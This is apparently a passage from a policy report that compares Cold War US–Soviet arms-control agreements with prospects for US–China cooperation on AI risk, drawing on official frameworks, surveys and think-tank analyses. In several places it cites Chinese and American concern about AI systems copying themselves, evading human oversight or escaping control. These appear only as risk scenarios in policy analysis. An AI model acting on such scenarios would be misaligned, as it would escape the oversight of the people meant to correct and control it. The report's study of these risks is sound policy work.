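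The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It provided for a teleprinter link, and each side maintained the equipment on its own territory. The link used a standard encryption method, so neither side had to reveal its secret ciphers. The US government wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy (official account, reproduced in FAS's *Hotline*). Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward".

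Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The two governments modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. The 1984 agreement came at one of the worst moments in their relationship, less than a year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

### Rules for warships

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew quickly and began to shadow American ships around the world. Ships bumped each other and aircraft flew mock attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Both navies wanted to prevent one captain's mistake from starting a war, but each also wanted to keep watching and pressuring the other.

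The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. In the main dispute, the Soviet side wanted a fixed limit on how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, while the Americans preferred general rules of good conduct. Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that the two navies could sign in May 1972 only because the Soviet side gave way on the promise that the issue could be reopened later. The two sides still hadn't settled it 45 years later.

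The Incidents at Sea Agreement required crews to avoid collisions, use common signals, and stop simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges. It did not limit how many ships each side could have or where on the high seas they could sail. Each navy could see for itself whether the other obeyed, and the two met every year to review complaints.

In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet crews of violating the Incidents at Sea agreement eight times around the landing ship *Harlan County*. American naval leaders considered postponing that year's review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon legal adviser talked them out of it by arguing that the review was the place to seek redress and that a delay would let Moscow claim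 the Americans had breached the agreement. The delegation flew to Moscow but skipped the lavish hospitality, and the Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped once the Americans raised them at the annual meeting. The Americans had also changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. The two sides were still meeting in 2017, despite some breaks of several years. Winkler was still arguing for the agreement's value after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

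Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian of international relations, is more skeptical. He argues that both governments mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". Bogart, in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book on the subject, notes that the book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US navy and its Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts. Zhang is probably right about the motives, but the agreement never aimed to end the rivalry. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many incidents would have occurred if there had been no agreement.

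### Two test explosions

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They took 16 years to ratify it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure a blast. The United States favoured CORRTEX, which measures the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviet Union preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance.

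In 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they agreed to test the measurement methods by having each country set off a bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion there. The explosions took place in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September.

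The two countries shared an interest in settling a technical dispute, and the stakes were modest because the treaty would still let both test and build weapons. But the visits revealed information that each side normally kept secret. An American involved said in the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set* that his side had never before seen Soviet yields or geological data. Each government could accept this because it got the same kind of access in return.

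The experiment had served its purpose when the treaty entered into force in 1990. But the new checks were little used, because the Soviet Union carried out its last test that year and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

### The ban on biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. No crisis prompted the convention, and the United States gave up little by signing because it had already ended its programme. Both governments had an interest in keeping biological weapons away from other countries, and neither could be sure of confining an epidemic to its enemies.

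The convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet leaders decided to build a large new programme based on recent advances in biotechnology at about the time Nixon closed the American one. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a document prepared for the US House of Representatives, the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. They belonged to three ministries and to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme lasted at least into the 1990s.

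US intelligence had run a disinformation campaign about American weapons research, but the House document, whose author interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the campaign had no effect on the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Moscow apparently saw a military advantage in doing so, and nobody could check whether it was complying.

RAND's method would probably have given the Soviet Union a "yes" for alignment on this issue in 1972. Moscow endorsed the ban, signed it and ratified it three years later.

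### Danger and advantage compared

| Case | Shared danger | Advantage a deal put at risk | Trigger | Exchanged or checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Very high | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing | No deal |
| Locks, early 1960s | High | Almost none | Fear of unauthorised use | An idea, unchecked | Soviet response unclear |
| Hotline, 1963 | High | Almost none | Cuban missile crisis | Messages | Lasted |
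| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Medium to high | Low | Collisions | Rules, with yearly reviews | Lasted |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | High | High for Moscow | Nixon's renunciation | Promises, unchecked | Moscow cheated |
| Joint test measurements, 1988 | Low | Low | New Soviet leadership | Measurements on site | Treaty in force |

The ratings are rough and easy to fit to known outcomes. Even so, high shared danger clearly wasn't enough to produce cooperation. The danger in 1946 was at least as great as in any of the other cases, but the two sides reached no agreement, while weapons scientists cooperated closely on two test explosions with little danger at stake.

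The successes and failures differ more clearly in how much advantage a deal put at risk. Both failed deals would have required a government to give up a weapon it wanted, and none of the successful ones did. But a risk to a government's advantage didn't always prevent a deal. The day after the two navies signed their agreement in Moscow, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences.

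### What crises did

A crisis can make leaders act on an idea that officials have had for years. Officials had discussed a US–Soviet hotline for eight years before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the two governments agreed to set one up only eight months after it. The crisis removed the obstacle that RAND calls a lack of immediacy. No harder obstacle remained, because a hotline did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

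The naval collisions led to an agreement more slowly. Moscow took more than two years to accept the American offer of talks, and the two sides reached an agreement only as relations were improving. The Americans had begun work on locks for their nuclear weapons before the Cuban missile crisis, and the joint measurements of nuclear tests followed a change of leadership rather than a scare.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* explains why a change of leadership might help rivals reach an agreement. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign anything. If political upheaval in the rival's capital makes the government less sure, an agreement with close monitoring may become worth the risk. This fits 1988 well, when the US government was trying to work out whether Gorbachev was serious.

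A scare also has to be visible to both sides to lead to an agreement. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The accident might have led to inspections, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat and kept up the story for more than a decade. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Neither event led to an agreement at the time. Visibility doesn't guarantee an agreement either, since the Baruch Plan failed even though the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was known worldwide.

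### Why safety measures came first

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) offers an explanation for the order of these agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side win a war. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

Their model gives a condition for a deal that relies only on spying and other outside observation. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the deal can hold if

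[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which caps the rewards the cheater can lose. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 40 for S, 100 for G and 5 for k, the other side needs at least a 22% chance of detecting an attempt. If the weapon is worth twice as much, the required chance rises to 84%. If S also doubles because an arms race has become more dangerous, it falls to 30%. As in the simpler games, a greater shared danger can offset a larger advantage, and here better detection can also offset it.

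If outside observation isn't enough, the two sides need inspections, which may expose too much. Baruch's plan ran into this problem. Henry Wallace, then commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Each side could largely check compliance with the hotline agreement and the naval rules without inspections. A government knows whether its rival has answered a message, and a captain can see whether a Soviet destroyer has cut across his bow. Limits on missiles became practical once each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered arms that each side could monitor by itself, and that governments accepted inspections only where these revealed little beyond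 compliance.

It is unclear whether small steps such as the hotline built the trust for larger ones. Kennedy hoped the hotline would lead to wider measures, and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within two months. But the first limits on missiles took another nine years. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles and both countries had good satellites, so those limits might well have come without the hotline.

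### The cases nobody counts

People who argue from precedent mostly remember agreements, because signing ceremonies, archives and anniversaries leave more of a record than dangers that two governments recognised and did nothing about. Suppose, hypothetically, that Washington and Moscow faced 40 shared dangers and reached agreements on ten. A historian who remembers eight of those agreements and two of the failures will think the two governments cooperated on 80% of the dangers, when the true rate was 25%.

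The six cases here, four successes and two failures, were not chosen at random, so their success rate is not a reliable estimate of how often a shared danger leads to an agreement. They can still show how a shared danger led to an agreement or failed to.

One way to reduce the problem is to look for failures deliberately. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, compares a success, a partial success and a failure. The failure is Open Skies, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other fly over their territory to check for war preparations. Moscow rejected it two weeks later. Another way is to look for what successful agreements left out. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had no rules for submarines operating against each other, at American insistence, although American and Soviet submarines had already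 collided under water. In 1992, twenty years after the agreement, an American submarine collided with a Russian one in the Barents Sea.

Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year among all the world's states. This suggests that cooperation is rare, but its rate can't be calculated because nobody has counted the occasions on which an agreement might have helped. The catalogue also misses some successes, because a government may restrain itself without signing anything, as it might after hearing about the locks on a rival's nuclear weapons.

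### From Moscow to Beijing

In 1998 Washington and Beijing signed a maritime agreement that adopted many provisions of the 1972 US–Soviet naval agreement, including the annual meetings. American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the talks. The 1998 agreement left out the special signals that had helped American and Soviet captains understand each other's intentions.

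The US–China maritime talks have proved less durable under strain than the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. American officials still went to Moscow for the agreement's annual review after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Beijing cut off the maritime talks, among other channels, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A channel for reducing accidents needs very little trust, but both governments must value it more than the chance to show displeasure by closing it.

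AI differs from nuclear weapons and warships in ways that weaken any argument from these cases. Private companies build most frontier AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, whereas governments owned the bombs and the ships. Limits on AI are also hard to verify because there are no silos or warheads to count, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states are reluctant to restrict technology with valuable civilian uses. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took four years from offer to signature, and several generations of AI models would be released in that time. Still, the hotline and the naval rules didn't depend on counting weapons or trusting the other side's promises, and the planned AI incident channel follows the same approach. The cases therefore support agreements on warnings and rules of conduct, but not limits on what companies may build. They only partly support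 sharing safety techniques, because a lock didn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

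## How the two governments describe AI risk and its importance

Official texts on AI could mislead anyone judging whether the two governments' interests align, as Soviet statements on atomic inspections would have in 1946. They are still the natural place to start, because both governments have published a great deal about AI and outsiders can see little else. There is less evidence on stakes, and it is harder to compare.

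### Forty-four documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. They include regulations, technical standards, Communist Party documents, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The study excludes international declarations to focus on how each country describes AI at home. This is sensible, because governments can easily sound responsible when they address foreign audiences.

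Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line in the original languages. They marked each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, using an adapted version of Georgetown University's classification scheme, AGORA. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese.

They then graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" means most or all of the material shows the two countries understanding the subject the same way. "Moderate" means some overlap with important differences, and "weak" means most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

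| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; systems that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
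| Weak | Lack of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilots and test sites |

The two countries agreed more about the risks of AI than about how to govern it. Overlap was at least moderate on seven of the eight risks, but on only eight of the 13 ways of governing AI. One of the subjects with weak overlap, limits on data and computing power, is central to the dispute over chips.

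The two risks with strong grades both concern ordinary product quality. American and Chinese standards bodies both want companies to tell users about the systems they are using and want those systems to work properly. Neither country loses anything when the other's chatbots become more reliable, so this overlap is closer to harmony than to a basis for a deal.

The category closest to shared danger is "dangerous capabilities", and its "moderate" grade combines quite different findings. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although American documents mentioned them more often. Texts from both countries mentioned AI that could help with cyberattacks. American companies were much more worried than Chinese ones about AI's power to persuade people. Chinese documents expressed some concern about systems that copy themselves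 or evade human oversight, but Americans discussed this far more widely.

Both governments also wanted companies to test models before release, but the tests differed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI emphasised weapons and cyber capabilities, while Chinese tests dealt mainly with what a model might write. A benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography.

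### How much weight the grades can bear

Two of the researchers graded each case of overlap separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They did not calculate a formal reliability score, which would compare how often two readers agree with how often they would agree by chance. With only three grades to choose from, two people who assigned the 21 grades at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree on about 39% of them. The published results do not show how far the researchers' initial agreement exceeded that level.

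Companies supplied 48% of the Chinese quotations but only 12% of the American ones. Another 85% of the American quotations came from executive branch documents. The study therefore partly compares Chinese companies with the American government. This may exaggerate the overlap, because Chinese companies follow American practice closely. A Tencent white paper, for instance, discusses the tests that American developers run.

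A bigger problem is that Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis in June 2024, and many of their American quotations came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. They expected some continuity in American policy, including chip controls, work on technical standards and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing, but acknowledged that the new administration avoided even the word "safety".

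Siddiqui and colleagues' method improves on RAND's in one respect. They examined both countries' texts in the same way, whereas RAND's team compared Chinese statements with a list of American aims. But Siddiqui and colleagues did not measure how much either government cared about each subject.

### Official texts since 2024

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the basic assumption is that AI is a race the United States can and should win. In the plan, the administration told its standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The overlap between the two governments on bias has therefore probably shrunk.

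American policy still addressed catastrophic risks after the change of government. The plan calls for officials to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for more research into understanding and controlling AI systems. Werbach writes that American safety work has narrowed to subjects where failure could endanger national security.

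Meanwhile, Chinese policy documents were giving more space to the same subjects. A standards committee called TC260 prepares the main series, the AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. The first version, in September 2024, already included a scenario in which future AI obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The September 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

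Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found that the second version discusses weapons in more depth. Its drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data. They suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. They also graded risks on a five-step scale, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

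*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260 published on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It also has a new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

If Siddiqui and colleagues graded today's texts, their rating of the overlap on dangerous capabilities might rise from "moderate" and their rating on bias might fall. That would be encouraging for cooperation on shared dangers, because the two governments would overlap more on catastrophes that cross borders and less on product quality. But the Action Plan also calls on American officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write rules for AI. Although the administration shares some of Beijing's fears, it also regards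 joint work on rules as part of its competition with China.

American policy on testing changed again in June 2026. An executive order from Trump called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the resulting process as classified, focused on cyber capabilities and incomplete. No single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for discussing them with Beijing.

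### The same words for different things

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American engineer who hears that a Chinese model has passed a safety test may assume the test covered accidents or weapons, but it may have covered something different.

China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 types of safety risk in training data and generated content. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Others include discrimination, breaches of copyright and harm to the national image. The list does not include weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, though it does include the promotion of terrorism.

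Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each type of political or discriminatory content and 20 for each other type. A model meets this part of the standard if at least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. That pass mark may be reasonable for offensive or politically unwelcome text, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a pathogen, because a model could pass with up to one in ten answers being dangerous.

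The US government is also concerned about what AI models say. The Action Plan calls for officials to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square does what Chinese regulators want but fails the American test. Both governments say they want trustworthy AI, but they want it to respond to questions on this subject in opposite ways.

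The word "control" has a similar problem. The 2025 framework refers to loss of control over AI systems, but also over knowledge of weapons, which is a problem of misuse. Sheehan and Singer add that, for the Communist Party, AI escaping human control would also mean AI escaping the party's control. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Only the last is clearly an aim Washington shares.

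Even when both governments mean the same thing by a word, they may want opposite outcomes. Siddiqui and colleagues found common ground on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Washington and Beijing each regard the other as a likely thief. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. American officials express similar worries about Chinese hackers. This would count as agreement in a study of risk perceptions, although each government would like secure networks at home and access to the other's.

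Under RAND's rules, AI as a whole would probably be rated "mixed" for alignment of interests and "high" for stakes. China has the same combination on outer space and cyberspace, but its cooperation ratings on those two issues differ, so the combination doesn't clearly predict cooperation on AI.

### What each government could lose or win

China's top leaders have described AI as a shared danger, though not consistently. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely threat that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver speed up with confidence, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Yet official accounts of the main sessions of China's World Internet Conference later that year barely mentioned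 AI. Concordia AI concluded that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving discussion of frontier risks there.

In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months later Chen described six main risks from AI, including threats to the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reported that Chen was concerned about hostile use of AI. His warning therefore combines a danger that both countries face with a fear of what foreigners might do to China.

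*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, attributes Beijing's greater sense of urgency to the hacking ability of the newest models. Before those models appeared, Chinese policymakers had concentrated on more immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety. If that account is right, Beijing came to see AI as more dangerous because of a capability it could observe. But an adversary could also use that capability, so Beijing's fear of AI and its fear of the United States rose together.

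American leaders send mixed messages too. Kratsios has spoken of avoiding shared risks. In September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe to protect the American lead over China, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

Both governments are much clearer about competitive advantage. The Action Plan promised that winning the AI race would bring economic strength, national security and a golden age. Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and Chinese planners describe the technology as "a new focus of international competition". But Werbach thinks the Trump administration expects someone to win the race, while Beijing treats AI as a means to other ends and sees no obvious finish to the competition.

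Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reached a similar view in July 2026, describing a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries use, who writes the global rules and whose industries profit most from AI. RAND's model of the race to AGI implies that a government that expects one decisive victory should feel more pressure to race than one that expects a long contest.

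Beijing may care about leading as much as Washington does. A country slightly behind has good reason to describe the race as long, whatever it privately believes. Chinese leaders might also change their minds if they came to think that self-improving AI could give a country a lasting lead, and the preface to the 2026 framework suggests that their advisers are watching that possibility.

### Surveys and games

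Surveys could provide evidence that officials have not shaped, but few ask the same questions about severe risks in both countries. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though Ipsos's online sample in China was more urban, educated and affluent than the population. However, the question also covers everyday uses of AI. Someone can like a translation app and still fear a pandemic created with AI, or dislike AI at work without believing that it could escape human control.

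In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 28 years among those who took their first degree in China and 76 among those who took it in the United States. Progress since then has made the American figure look far too cautious, but the gap shows that experts in the two countries can differ widely about timing, which affects how urgent any danger seems. In a 2023 survey by the same group, 2,778 researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. That figure combines respondents from all countries, so it doesn't show whether Chinese and American researchers are equally worried.

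Policy exercises give some idea of how governments might behave but very little of what they value. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and companies developing advanced AI. They reported in 2024 that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. But someone playing Beijing shows only what that player thinks Beijing would do. To learn from such games how each side sees the stakes, researchers would need to run the same scenario separately with Chinese and American officials and compare their choices, including what each team would give up for an agreement.

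### What the governments pay for

Public statements are weak evidence of a government's priorities because a government can make them without meaning them. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere about AI safety or merely tactical, and that a sincere government would publish a safety framework with 95% probability and a tactical one with 80%. Seeing the framework should raise the observer's confidence that the government is sincere from 50% to only about 54%.

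Now suppose a sincere government would hold back one of its best models for safety reasons with 40% probability, and a tactical one with 5%. If the government does hold one back, the observer's confidence that it is sincere should rise to 89%. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only to about 39%, because even a sincere government might not have done it. The probabilities are invented, but they show why actions that require a sacrifice deserve more weight than speeches, and why the absence of one such action proves little.

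China has binding rules for AI, while the American federal government has a voluntary framework for testing models. Sheehan and Singer report that the main reason for China's rules has been control of politically sensitive content. The rules are therefore good evidence of how much Beijing values control of information, but much weaker evidence that it fears a shared catastrophe.

Beijing has so far imposed few requirements on companies to address frontier AI risks. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the first national AI security standards, issued in 2025, dealt with current harms. The newsletter later reported that a clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no new legal requirements. The governance framework is not compulsory either. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it a yardstick for regulators to use when supervising companies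 (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)).

In 2026, TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety, and CAICT expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. In May, regulators issued joint guidelines on AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and let users keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times. These measures require real work from companies but fall far short of limiting what they may build.

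The strongest American action came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Few governments have imposed such a burden on one of their own leading companies. But export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so the action may have had more to do with protecting an advantage than with avoiding a shared disaster.

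Both governments have made far larger sacrifices to gain an advantage in AI than to reduce its risks. Washington has accepted large losses for American chip companies. In April 2025, Nvidia said that new licensing rules for one of its chips would cost it up to $5.5 billion. Beijing has taken a hard line on imports of Nvidia chips, although Chinese developers want more computing power. State-backed investors also set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association was founded in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Later that year, it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

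Spending comparisons can mislead, because a safety test costs much less than a chip factory even for a government that takes safety very seriously. If either government accepted a delay to a leading model because of a danger both countries share, that would be stronger evidence of how seriously it takes safety.

### Is Beijing sincere?

Those who take China's concern at face value can argue that a government trying only to impress foreigners would have little reason to give its own bureaucracy so many instructions on AI risk. Sheehan and Singer judge that the 2025 framework was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They note that officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. The first framework had also led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months.

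The Communist Party also has selfish reasons to fear loss of control over AI. It spends heavily on managing information and preventing organised opposition, so it would not want AI systems that nobody can direct. Its concern could therefore be sincere even if it is selfish. That is enough for forecasting cooperation, because Keohane's account of cooperation doesn't require goodwill.

Sceptics also have good evidence. AI Frontiers describes the safety association as built mainly to represent China abroad, and frontier safety as secondary to development and growth. When that article appeared, none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a patchy record. TC260's drafters call innovation and development the "first priority" in the 2026 framework. In September 2026, Beijing dismissed American calls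 to slow down, days after its security minister had warned of the dangers.

Schaefer thinks Beijing's tighter rules and its willingness to slow the release of models also make sense as part of a long-term effort to win markets and shape global rules. If she is right, China may give up less by delaying a release than it appears to, since a reputation for reliable models could help Chinese companies sell them. Such delays would then be weaker evidence that Beijing takes AI risk seriously, though they would otherwise be the most persuasive kind.

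The domestic evidence suggests that Beijing's concern is sincere. Officials have included loss of control over AI in successive technical documents, and those documents have begun to affect what developers must do. But nothing in the record yet shows that Beijing would give up much growth or influence to reduce a shared danger. Beijing could fear AI and still reject a slowdown because it also fears a permanent American lead.

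An action that serves neither political control nor commercial advantage would be a useful test of whether Chinese regulators fear a shared danger. If they stopped a company from releasing a popular model that had passed the political tests because it helped novices make pathogens, such fear would be the most natural explanation. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The staged release is some evidence of such fear, but it would be stronger evidence if regulators had required it and explained the danger they had in mind.

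Beijing has the same difficulty in judging American warnings. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War" tactic. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race worsens this mistrust because officials start to read even precautions as strategic moves. Washington could ease some of that suspicion by accepting burdens at home first, but only if Chinese officials could see that it had done so.

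## Analysts' assessments of AI, issue by issue

Mistrust between Washington and Beijing affects every discussion of AI, but it hinders cooperation more on some issues than on others. Analysts who assess AI issue by issue tend to expect cooperation on some issues and conflict on others, so their work is more useful to a forecaster than a judgment on AI as a whole.

### Five problems for national security

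Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company about to release a model equal to a million programmers from the top 1% of their profession. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Mitre and his colleagues at RAND had identified five problems AGI might cause. It could produce decisive new weapons, shift power between states, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own, or make the world less stable.

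Michael Chase and William Marcellino, also of RAND, applied this list to the United States and China in a 2025 paper. For each problem, they asked what incentives it would create for conflict, competition and cooperation. The incentives differ because each of the five problems has a different mix of shared danger and advantage.

A decisive new weapon gives its owner almost nothing but advantages, so a government that expects its rival to build one first has a reason to race, or even to attack before the weapon is ready. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models this contest, starting with a single prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side sabotages the other. Adding decisive weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds to the model makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is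 surprising, since Axelrod and Keohane expected repetition to help. Adding growing dangers such as misuse makes cooperation more plausible, but mainly cooperation to stop the technology from spreading.

Power could also shift slowly, for example if AI made one economy grow faster than the other for many years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, and adds that AI could leave both sides unsure which is stronger. A slow shift gives governments more time to negotiate than a sudden breakthrough. But the country gaining power still can't credibly promise never to use its new strength, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

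Neither government wants terrorists to have a pathogen, so preventing AI from helping non-experts make one is the clearest case for cooperation. But the precautions may burden one country more than the other. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that almost all Chinese models are open source. Users can download and modify them, which makes it hard to keep the developer's safeguards in place. Restricting such models might make misuse harder, but it would take away China's main way of spreading its technology at home and abroad.

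AI systems acting on their own are mostly a shared danger, although precautions take time that a rival could use to catch up. Such systems could also start a conflict by accident. Xiao warns that a government might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate before it had time to investigate.

The last problem, instability, can result from any of the other four. If each government thinks the other is close to a breakthrough, both may prepare to strike even though neither wants a war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

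Chase and Marcellino concluded that at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better able to avoid bad outcomes. In a passage quoted in RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), they wrote that it would take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", which they wanted to begin at once. Their conclusion concerns the benefits of cooperation, not how likely the two governments are to cooperate. RAND's earlier study of 22 issues, by contrast, included ratings that readers could later compare with events.

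### How incentives change as AGI gets closer

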